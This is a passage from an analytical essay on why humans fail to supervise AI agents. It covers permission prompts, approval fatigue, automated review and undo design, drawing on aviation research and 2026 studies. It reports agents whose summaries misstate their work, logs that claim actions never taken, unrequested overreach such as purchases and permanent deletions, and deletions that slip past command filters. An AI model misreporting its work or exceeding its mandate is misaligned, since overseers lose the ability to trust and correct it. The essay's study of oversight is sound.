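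In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. They point out that a supervisor is supposed to follow plans, reasoning, tool calls and results that appear faster than anyone can read them. They also argue that relying on agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The point about speed is easier to accept because anyone can see it by watching an agent work.

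### Losing track of the mode

Typists in `ed` entered append mode by typing a command, but pilots of highly automated aircraft could end up in a mode they had not knowingly chosen. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied how this happens. Their *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) describes the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, in which a pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the plane was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, his selection also activated a mode called OPEN DESCENT. In that mode the engines idle and any programmed altitude limits have no effect.

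The cockpit displayed the active mode. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilot did not expect the mode to change and so may not have been watching the indicator. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to avoid the crash because the engines were idling.

Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated flight full of awkward events. When the pilots had to abandon a takeoff, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. A few of these pilots described the settings correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but failed to use it in time. Only four of the 20 handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of the four said he was just following standard procedure. Some pilots also entered a new target and were surprised when the plane did not respond. They had not activated a mode that would act on the target, and seem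 to have assumed that stating it was enough, as it would be with a human colleague.

Sarter and Woods blamed what they called "buggy" mental models and opaque indications. *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter's later review of about twenty years of research, still lists poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main causes. That supports Norman, but the two causes are hard to separate, because a pilot with a poor model of the automation doesn't know when to look at the display.

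Supervisors of agents can lose track of the mode in similar ways. In Claude Code, a person can approve one command and switch to auto mode in the same answer, much as the pilot changed the mode by selecting an altitude. Other changes happen without any action from the user. Compaction, for example, apparently removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

### What an agent's summary leaves out

Language models can now provide the running commentary that Norman wanted from an autopilot. But the same model chooses the actions and writes the commentary, and what it writes can differ from what happened.

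Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' closing messages with the harness's record of their tool calls in 5,851 sessions where developers were working on their own projects. A closing message referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the message and asked to reconstruct the kinds of action the agent had taken recovered roughly a fifth of the record.

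A summary should leave out routine steps, such as every file the agent read, but destructive actions can easily be lost among them. The sessions averaged about 65 tool calls, and only 0.3% of all calls matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. An agent may well be more likely to mention a deletion than its fortieth file read, so it would be wrong to conclude that ten deletions in eleven go unreported. But a supervisor can't assume that nothing was deleted just because the summary doesn't mention a deletion.

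Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further the work departed from the agent's stated plan, the more the closing message tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. People who approved the plan and compare the closing message with it therefore find that the two match and have no reason to look further.

The researchers tried to measure how often the messages were false, but did not succeed. They had a language model judge whether the record supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, but the person reading the same records accepted only 36. The sample was not designed to represent all claims, so these figures do not give a rate of false reporting, but they suggest caution about having one model check another's account.

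Sometimes the false information is in a log instead of a summary. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

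Someone who types `rm` and sees nothing at least knows that the screen has not confirmed anything. This participant had what looked like confirmation.

### Code that looked fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people notice when an agent's work only appears correct. One of the researchers, Pattie Maes, argued for agents in the 1997 debate with Shneiderman.

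The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python. Each did six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. For each task, they asked a coding agent to write one function, and the agent put its code directly into the file. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before the participant could submit it. Participants could also read or edit the code, question the agent, or try the code on their own inputs.

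One of the three tasks in each round came with correct code. Another had an obvious defect, which made the checks fail and triggered a comment explaining what was wrong. The third had a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

One silent defect was in a program that kept a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

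Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had silent defects and usable results. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect, so it was almost useless as a sign that a defect remained.

Most of the participants who failed had not simply skipped the checking:

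| Stage of checking | Silent-defect tasks that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where participants reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

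Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking works better. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked averaged 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it, and were more informative than their confidence.

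Programming skill made a clear difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six people called themselves beginners and seven advanced. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. As Norman would expect, a better mental model seems to have helped, though it was a model of the code rather than of the agent.

An obvious failure made people more attentive, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second figure comes from only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. However, the difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, and it fits Bainbridge's view that people stop monitoring equipment that keeps working.

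Results improved from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant said the first-round results made them suspect a trap, but an ordinary user of an agent would have less reason to suspect one.

Nobody in the experiment deleted anything, so the figure of 28 in 71 does not show how often supervisors overlook a deletion. Faulty code stays in the file until somebody inspects it, but by then a deleted file may be unrecoverable. A missing folder is also easier to spot than an ignored refund, provided someone looks in the right place.

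The way the checking failed probably does carry over. Participants correctly saw that the checks had passed, but drew a conclusion that this did not support. Suppose the developer with the Windows junctions had looked for the test folder after the agent finished and found it gone, as requested. That result would also have been accurate, but it would not have shown what had happened to the live files the junctions linked to.

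The mismatch explanation also does not easily account for the experiment, in which some participants relied on the checks even though the instructions had told them what the checks could not establish. A person can understand a tool correctly and still fail to apply that understanding when it matters, as also happened to the pilots who could explain the throttle only afterwards.

### What practitioners can and cannot see

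Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Of the survey respondents, 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 41 people must have had these doubts while believing they fully understood their agents.

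Interviewees felt sure of what they could inspect, mainly the output and the changed files. They were much less sure how an agent decided when to ask permission, what it did with their data, and what its subagents (agents it starts to do part of the work) were doing. One found that the reasoning disappeared once the final answer arrived. Another understood individual permission messages well enough but, after bypassing permissions, no longer knew what the agent was doing.

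| Survey response | Share |
|---|---|
| Review the agent's changes by hand | 73.9% |
| Check reasoning, logs or the sequence of actions | 67.0% |
| Use another tool or agent to check | 39.1% |
| Sometimes cut short or skip the reasoning because of time, fatigue or overload | 42.1% |
| Want lasting records or audit logs | 57.9% |
| Want finer control over permissions or resources | 56.1% |
| Want more transparency about the agent's activity | 47.7% |
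| Want to see more clearly what the agent accessed | 45.8% |

The last five rows come from the 107 people who went on to the later questions. All the figures are self-reports from volunteers, and people tend to overstate how carefully they check. The programming experiment also showed that people who review the changes may not review them well.

People ask for more records even though they skip the reasoning the agent already shows them. A log they can search after a file goes missing serves a different purpose from reasoning they are supposed to read as it appears. One interviewee wanted a picture of the file system showing where the agent had been and what it had seen, which nobody could get from the agent's commentary.

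### Three displays that transfer

The aviation researcher Earl Wiener liked to say that pilots of automated aircraft most often asked what the system was doing, why it was doing that and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question: how had they got into that mode? An agent will readily answer all four, but a supervisor also needs answers that do not depend on the agent's own account. Three kinds of display could provide some of them.

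The most useful would show effects instead of commands. The harness or the operating system can compare the files before and after a command and list what changed. After `rm paper*`, the researcher would see that four files had gone and that paper.final was one of them. Gupta would have seen files disappearing one after another while he was supposed to be moving them. For actions outside the computer, the harness should show the other party's record wherever it can get one. Fowler's credit card app, unlike Operator, had the correct total for his eggs. (Showing effects before they happen is better still, but usually requires staging.)

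Agents also need a visible permission mode. Claude Code already has one, but the Bangalore crash shows why a small indicator may not be enough. People look at an indicator when they expect it to change, so they can miss the unexpected changes, which are the dangerous ones. The harness should interrupt the user briefly when the mode changes, perhaps with a sound, since Sarter and Woods noted that a pilot's eyes are often busy. It should also display the consequence, such as "deletions in this folder will now run without asking", because a name like "accept edits" doesn't make that obvious. The harness should give the same signal when compaction may have removed a standing instruction.

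An alert that the result differs from the request would come closest to Norman's talkative first officer, but it is the hardest feedback to build. Norman wrote that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report one particular anomaly, but nobody could do it for the general case. Sarter and Woods doubted for similar reasons that a system could reliably block wrong actions. It would have to identify what the user intended, and if it relied on guesses, it would keep interrupting the user.

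Although language models are far better at inferring intentions than anything available in 1993, a model that has misunderstood a request won't detect the error in its result. The harness should therefore first check for problems it can detect without interpreting the user's intentions. It can report that a command failed and the agent continued, that a deletion reached outside the folder the user named, or that an agent asked only to search has spent money. These rules would have flagged Gupta's missing folder, the deletion through the junctions and the egg purchase.

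Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an average of about one irreversible command for every five sessions. Users should be able to tolerate alerts at that rate, though many would be for commands they wanted. The alerts would also miss many destructive commands. Gupta lost files to ordinary `move` commands, which a program that searches for dangerous words would not flag, and this is another reason to watch for a command's effects.

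### When more information makes things worse

Norman warned against systems that raise an alarm whenever a single instrument crosses a threshold, and Bainbridge wrote that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators. Salerno and colleagues conclude that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. If supervisors already skip the agent's reasoning, three more displays could overwhelm them.

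Two recent experiments suggest that the arrangement of information matters as well as the amount. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's record into a visual display. Twenty participants answered questions about real sessions, including where errors had occurred. They were more accurate with the display and averaged 44 seconds per question, compared with almost 100 with the agent's ordinary log. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a test in which eight people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. Both interfaces in that test offered the same categories of information, so the time saved did not come from having less to read.

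These results answer part of the objection. But participants looked for answers to questions the researchers had written, whereas a supervisor first has to think of the question. Most people in the programming experiment went wrong at that step.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closer to this problem in three studies with twelve people each. With the agent's standard display, participants found the record long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. In one task they had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. They found the most errors with a summary that set out the task's requirements.

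The final design listed those requirements together with the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it than with the standard display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. Still, a display that makes supervisors faster and more confident but no more accurate could do harm if they check less as a result.

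The sensible way to meet the objection is for the harness to show very little by default. It can keep the full record for anyone who needs to investigate, and interrupt the user only for changes of mode, destructive effects and clear departures from the request. Researchers testing such a display should measure how many errors people miss and how confident they are when they miss them, as well as how fast they work.

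Feedback of this kind can still arrive too late. A list of effects would not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, but it could have shown Crane immediately which volume was deleted and, if Railway had connected the list to its own records, that a disaster backup still existed.

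## Why people approve harmful actions

A supervisor can use a permission prompt to prevent harm because it appears before the agent acts, while a list of effects shows harm only afterward, but people often don't use the prompt this way. In an August 2026 experiment, participants wrote rules telling an assistant to ask before it acted. When it asked about actions that went beyond their request, they approved two-thirds of them.

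According to the mismatch explanation, people approve harmful actions because they do not understand them. The main rival explanation is that people understand the actions well enough but are not paying attention. Designers need to know which explanation is right, because a lack of understanding calls for better prompts, while inattention calls for fewer prompts.

### What each explanation predicts

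People may approve a harmful action because they read the request, don't understand it, and form a false belief about what will happen. Uninformative prompts, such as one to run `python3 setup.py`, make this more likely. If this is the main problem, harmful approvals should occur mostly on obscure requests, and both greater knowledge and clearer prompts should reduce them. The number of prompts should matter little, since a person who can't read shell commands will judge the third prompt no better than the thirtieth.

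Someone who isn't paying attention can approve a harmful action that they would have refused if they had read the request properly. If inattention is the cause, people should approve harmful requests about as often when the wording is clear as when it is obscure, and they should make more mistakes as the number of prompts grows. Rewording the prompts won't help much in that case, but sending fewer might.

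The two problems can make each other worse. People have less reason to read a command if they rarely understand it. Some of the users behind the 80 auto-approval reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection may have switched the prompts off because they learned so little from them.

A person can also approve a request they have read and understood, because an action that goes beyond the task can still look like a good idea.

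### Why confirmations failed before agents

In "Designing for Error", a 1986 chapter in the same book as "Cognitive Engineering", Clayton Lewis and Norman considered a person who tells a computer to delete the wrong file. When the computer asks whether they are sure, they confirm because they did mean to delete a file, and they don't check again which file they chose.

A person can read a confirmation question carefully and still approve a harmful deletion, because the question is about the part of the command they got right. Knowing more about `rm` or seeing fewer prompts would not help them. Langston's `del` command handled this problem better by listing the files.

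A supervisor can approve a harmful command even though they did not choose it and first see it in the confirmation prompt, because they did choose the task. For example, a researcher who has asked an agent to clear out old drafts sees `rm paper*` and recognises the deletion they wanted. They may confirm that deletion without noticing that the asterisk also matches `paper.final`.

The other long-standing explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it without consequences. Salerno and colleagues review studies in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. A 2015 brain-imaging study found that varying the appearance of warnings reduces this effect. Studies of Android permission requests, which ask users to give apps access to data, found that users paid limited attention to the requests and also had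 limited understanding of them, so even this older research does not point to a single cause.

Users who face prompt after prompt from an agent stop looking closely at what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues add that users are trying to get their own work done while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, and that every prompt interrupts their work.

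### Yan's simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three permission designs with 113 participants in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each participant supervised a scripted assistant through an imaginary day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finalizing travel plans. The day's stated goals required 11 of the actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass that nobody had requested.

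One group allowed or refused every action. A second group had automated review, in which a language model had judged each action in advance, letting 8 go ahead and sending 10 to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions that fit none of these categories ran automatically.

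| | Approve each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gaps were slightly larger (25 and 19 points) among the 94 people from the first round.

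The rules did little because most of them settled nothing. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules. Under the rules, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Only 15 of them ran automatically, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, 23 of the 35 chose to be asked. (They could not have known this when they wrote the rule.)

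Approval varied a good deal with the action:

| Overreach action | Approve each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
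| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Counting the phone call as a failure of supervision seems harsh, since it does no harm and might be useful. Excluding the call, the three groups approved 32%, 40% and 61% of the overreach they were asked about. The deletion is the clearest error, because it was permanent and had nothing to do with the trip. More than a third of the people in each group who saw the prompt still allowed it.

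The last column covers only people whose rule was "ask first". People who chose "never" saw no prompt, so those who did see one may have been more permissive to begin with. That cannot fully explain the difference, because 17 of all 35 rule-writers (49%) approved the deletion, compared with 36% of the people who had no rules.

Difficult wording probably does not explain these approvals. Every group saw the same plain descriptions, with the amount or recipient where there was one, and a request to permanently delete a timesheet is hard to misread. But the prompts left out the fact that the action was outside the task. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants about similar cases in which the assistant did something "you didn't ask it to touch" or "didn't ask for". In the rules group, 56 prompts were for kinds of overreach that the participant had earlier answered "never" to, and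 participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw a concrete case. Others may have understood the action but, without the reminder, not noticed that they had never requested it.

The experiment also gives some evidence that reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself lead people to reject more overreach. The first two groups both had to decide on all seven overreach actions. The group asked to approve every action saw them among 11 required actions, while the automated-review group saw them among only three. The automated-review group still approved slightly more overreach (46% against 40%), although it spent about 12 seconds on each prompt and the other group about 8. Part of the extra time may reflect the absence of easy decisions.

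The difference between those two groups is small enough to be chance, and 18 prompts in a few minutes is a light load, so fatigue could still do harm in a working day with hundreds of prompts. But the result does show that people approve a lot of overreach before they have had time to get tired.

The automated reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved almost half. A harness that blocked actions instead of asking about them would have stopped all seven, but also three that the user needed, including a ride to the airport.

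Yan could not establish why rule-writers approved more than the others. They may have assumed that whatever reached them was probably fine because their rules had already filtered out anything objectionable. That would be a false belief about the harness, and the mismatch explanation would apply. Or they may already have been inclined to agree, having chosen "ask first" over "never". Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, even where protection was weaker.

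No participant had real money or files at stake, and some may have wanted the insurance. A working version of the rules would also produce errors, because the harness has to match each tool to a rule. Yan built a classifier for this, and in simulated bans on whole categories it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### What developers report

Yan's participants had no technical background. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

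Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. People who read code carefully can presumably read most shell commands, so they probably don't skip close review because they lack understanding. They seem to give their attention to the code, which they can reread later, rather than to the prompt.

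Developers who had heard of problems with agents were also more likely to report approving actions without close review. Among the 147 who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of the 46 who had heard of none. The first group's odds of doing so were 3.02 times as high, or 2.76 times as high after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents and how they had been recruited. Developers working on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

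Developers who hear about accidents may do more work with agents and so face more prompts, which the survey did not count. That is a more likely explanation than hearing about accidents making people careless. The finding still gives less reason to hope that general warnings will make supervisors careful. But Norman's argument is about knowing what the command on the screen will do, which is different from knowing that agents sometimes leak passwords.

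One result in the survey supports Norman. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands, and three other types of action, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. General carefulness does not easily explain the result, because careful code reviewers did no better than anyone else overall. Still, only six of the 76 tested combinations of review practice and action type were significant. In one of those six, people who consulted documentation were more likely to approve access to sensitive files without close review.

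Half the respondents also said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. They knew they didn't understand it and took a risk to save time, so they had no false belief to correct, and they may have been paying attention.

These findings all come from people's own reports of their habits, and the associations do not show causation. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance is sensible, so the 64% is not an error rate.

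### Approvals in everyday use

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues that such a high rate suggests many people click without reading.

A high approval rate alone does not show that people review requests poorly. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so the same people are willing to refuse an agent. But plans appear less often than permission prompts and are written in ordinary language, and either difference could explain why users reject them more. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring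 a different design.

The settings people choose are easier to interpret. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule permits nearly as much as the first, because a Python program can delete files as thoroughly as `rm` can. A user who writes a rule for `python` may well think the exception is small. Of everything in the usage data, this looks most like a wrong mental model, though some of those users surely know what the rule permits and want the convenience.

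Many people turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

People also tend to use automatic approval more as they gain experience. *Measuring agent autonomy*, an unofficial summary of a report that Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users fully auto-approve roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users over 40%. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of the same report, shows that experienced users also interrupt more often, with interruptions in 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions and around 9% for those with more.

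This may be a reasonable change of method, since someone who watches the agent and steps in is still supervising, even if they no longer read prompts. But they have to interrupt in time, and developers mostly interrupt for reasons other than preventing harm. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

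### One dangerous command among routine ones

For its August article, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the answer. (Approving it ran nothing dangerous.)

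The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% is the best evidence for approval fatigue among these results. The testers presumably knew as much about shell commands at the end of a session as at the start, so ignorance does not explain why they got worse. But people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who met the dangerous command early, for instance by working faster and reading less throughout.

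But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even near the start. They may already have formed the habit over months of clicking "allow" at work. They may not have recognised the danger, although Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous. Or they may have reasoned, correctly, that they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed described destructive actions as one of their firmer boundaries, and a developer protecting their own files might have been more careful than these testers were.

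Anthropic did not report whether the testers could recognize the command as dangerous when someone pointed the command out to them. Knowing this would have made it much easier to distinguish testers who couldn't tell it was dangerous from those who didn't look at it.

### Automated review

Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review (auto mode) the default for most individual and team subscribers. The company benefits when agents run for longer without stopping, so it has a reason to prefer this conclusion. Its published error rates do at least include some unflattering ones:

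| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of harmful overreach (March) | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (March) | Missed 5.7% |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents (March) | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| The dangerous commands from the tester study (August) | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company (August) | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

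The tests used different material, so the lower August figures do not measure how much the reviewer improved. The first row is the most relevant to overreach, but it has only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In the tester study, the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked only 6 that the reviewer had let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The reviewer's performance stayed level as sessions grew longer. Willison accepted that constant confirmations do not keep people safe, but noted that the remaining 11% of dangerous commands would still have run.

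Evidence from real work points the same way. Anthropic looked at sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own modes, another model graded the harm, and flagged sessions can't show how often harm occurs in the rest.

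The automated reviewer tends to fail differently from people. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined in March, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a set of proposed code changes tidied, but the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The user would know at once that they hadn't meant that, provided they read the approval prompt.

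Yan's automated-review group combined the two, with the reviewer picking out a few suspicious actions and the user judging whether they had wanted them. Users in this group still approved 46% of the overreach, so being asked less often did not make them good at noticing actions they had never requested.

In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August, it still advised people to review important changes to live systems themselves. The tester study suggests that few people stay that careful for long.

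### Agreeing with the agent

A human supervisor sees all of the agent's commentary and may read an explanation of why a step is necessary just before being asked to approve it. Anthropic's automated reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The engineers remove everything else the agent writes so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested how much such explanations sway people. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, which uses statistics to work out what causes what, analysed a dataset with a coding agent and had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its advice had no effect.

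They were paying attention, and afterwards most could accurately recall most of their decisions. But when they justified those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Neither option was wrong, so following the agent did no harm, and choosing a statistical method is very different from approving a deletion. But the trial shows that experts can understand a question, pay attention to it and still defer to the agent. At PocketOS, the agent guessed that the volume it was deleting belonged only to the staging environment. If the harness had stopped to ask for approval, and the agent had offered that guess as a reason, an alert supervisor might have approved the deletion even with a clear prompt.

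### Separating the explanations

The decline over a session in the tester study supports inattention as an explanation. The finding that careful code reviewers approve actions without close review also supports it, but more weakly. The broad rules for Python and the link between inspecting diffs and reviewing commands support lack of understanding. Neither explanation, in its simple form, fits Yan's experiment well, because the requests were plain and the prompts were few. People seemed to miss whether an action belonged to the task. That fits Lewis and Norman's point about confirmations, since "buy a lounge pass" looks like part of arranging a trip, just as `rm paper*` looks like part of clearing out drafts.

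The two experiments also differ too much for their results to be compared directly. Yan's participants, who had no technical background, blocked 60% of overreach when they approved every action, while professional testers blocked 14% of dangerous commands. But Yan's participants read plain English, had no other work to do and saw overreach in 7 of 18 actions. The testers read shell commands in the middle of a coding task and saw one bad request each. The differences in clarity, attention and how rare the danger was could each account for much of the gap.

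Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people review requests more closely when the prompt previews the effects, and less closely as prompts accumulate. These are two of the missing tests, and a single experiment could cover both. Researchers would give every participant the same harmful requests among ordinary ones, show half of them the bare command and half a list of what it would change, and vary the number of routine prompts in each group. At the end, they would show participants the requests they had approved and ask what each command would have done. Someone who answers correctly and says they would have refused probably didn't read the request carefully the first time. Someone who still thinks the command was harmless might have refused it if they had a better mental model.

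## Undo, staged changes and limits on access

Supervisors will approve some harmful actions because they misunderstand them or don't read the prompts. Lewis and Norman's advice in "Designing for Error" applies in both cases. Designers should assume that people will make errors, and make those errors easy to notice and reverse. Norman had argued in 1983, in "Design Rules Based on Analyses of Human Error", that designers should reduce the effects of errors as well as their number.

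### Designing for error

Norman later explained this approach by comparing human error to electrical noise. Engineers know that noise will corrupt some signals, so they use codes that detect and correct the damage. In 1988 a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands to Phobos 1, a Soviet probe on its way to Mars. The omission started a test routine meant only for use on the ground, and the probe tumbled out of control. An article in the journal *Science* attributed the loss to bad luck, but Norman thought the design was at fault. He argued that if noise had corrupted the command, everyone would have asked why the engineers had not protected against it, and that human error is at least as predictable.

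Norman also discussed a computer operator at Exxon who lost his job for erasing copies of thousands of documents, some possibly relevant to the Alaskan oil spill. The operator objected that none of the tapes were labeled "Do Not Destroy". Norman thought the report had too little detail to judge the case, but he argued that in a well-designed system the tapes' survival would not have depended on a label. An instruction in CLAUDE.md for an agent to leave a folder alone is the same kind of label.

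Lewis and Norman described six ways a system can respond to an error. It can block the input ("gagging"), warn the user, do nothing, correct the error itself, discuss the problem with the user ("let's talk about it") or ask the user to explain what they meant ("teach me"). The University of New Mexico's medical course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* gives the same list but credits the psychologist James Reason.

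All six work only if the system can detect an error, and often it can't. `rm paper *` is a valid command, and the request that deleted PocketOS's storage volume was also valid. Undo is useful because it also works on errors that neither the person nor the system detected at the time.

Someone still has to recognise the errors. Norman had suggested that people detect their own errors either by noticing that an action did not go as intended or by seeing a harmful result. Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, objected that this account, and the guidelines Lewis and Norman based on it, suited slips better than mistakes. Someone who makes a mistake carries out the action they intended, so comparing the action with the intention does not reveal the mistake. A supervisor, who did not type the command, is in an even worse position because they can't feel a finger slip and must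 rely on the result.

### What the "deleted" directory missed

Norman's version of `rm`, which moved files to a "deleted" directory until he logged off, was a small example of designing for error. Not everyone on the Unix mailing lists wanted such a command. ROBT (1981) asked what people should do when a disk was 99% full and deleted files still took up space. He also argued that any undo for files belonged in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and not in individual commands. A few weeks later, swatt (1981), in *More on safer rm*, proposed a scheme that would protect files without asking users to confirm deletions. He admitted that it would slow the system considerably, but thought that building it into the kernel would recover much of the lost speed.

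A post in a later discussion, *the file that got away*, identified a more serious weakness. A holding directory like Norman's would save files deleted by `rm paper *`, but not a file overwritten by sending output to it with `>`, as in `cat a b > a`. According to *File Deletion Is Forever* in The Art of Unix Programming, the older operating systems VMS and TOPS-20 kept a numbered earlier version whenever someone overwrote or deleted a file, and erased data only when a user explicitly removed a version.

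Agents make this weakness worse because they can delete a file in so many ways. Zhong and colleagues point out that a harness that filters commands to prevent deletion would have to recognise `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many others. An agent that happened to delete a file with Python would bypass a safer `rm`. ROBT's advice about the kernel, though meant to end the discussion, was sound because protection has to sit beneath all the commands.

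### Undo when two parties change the same data

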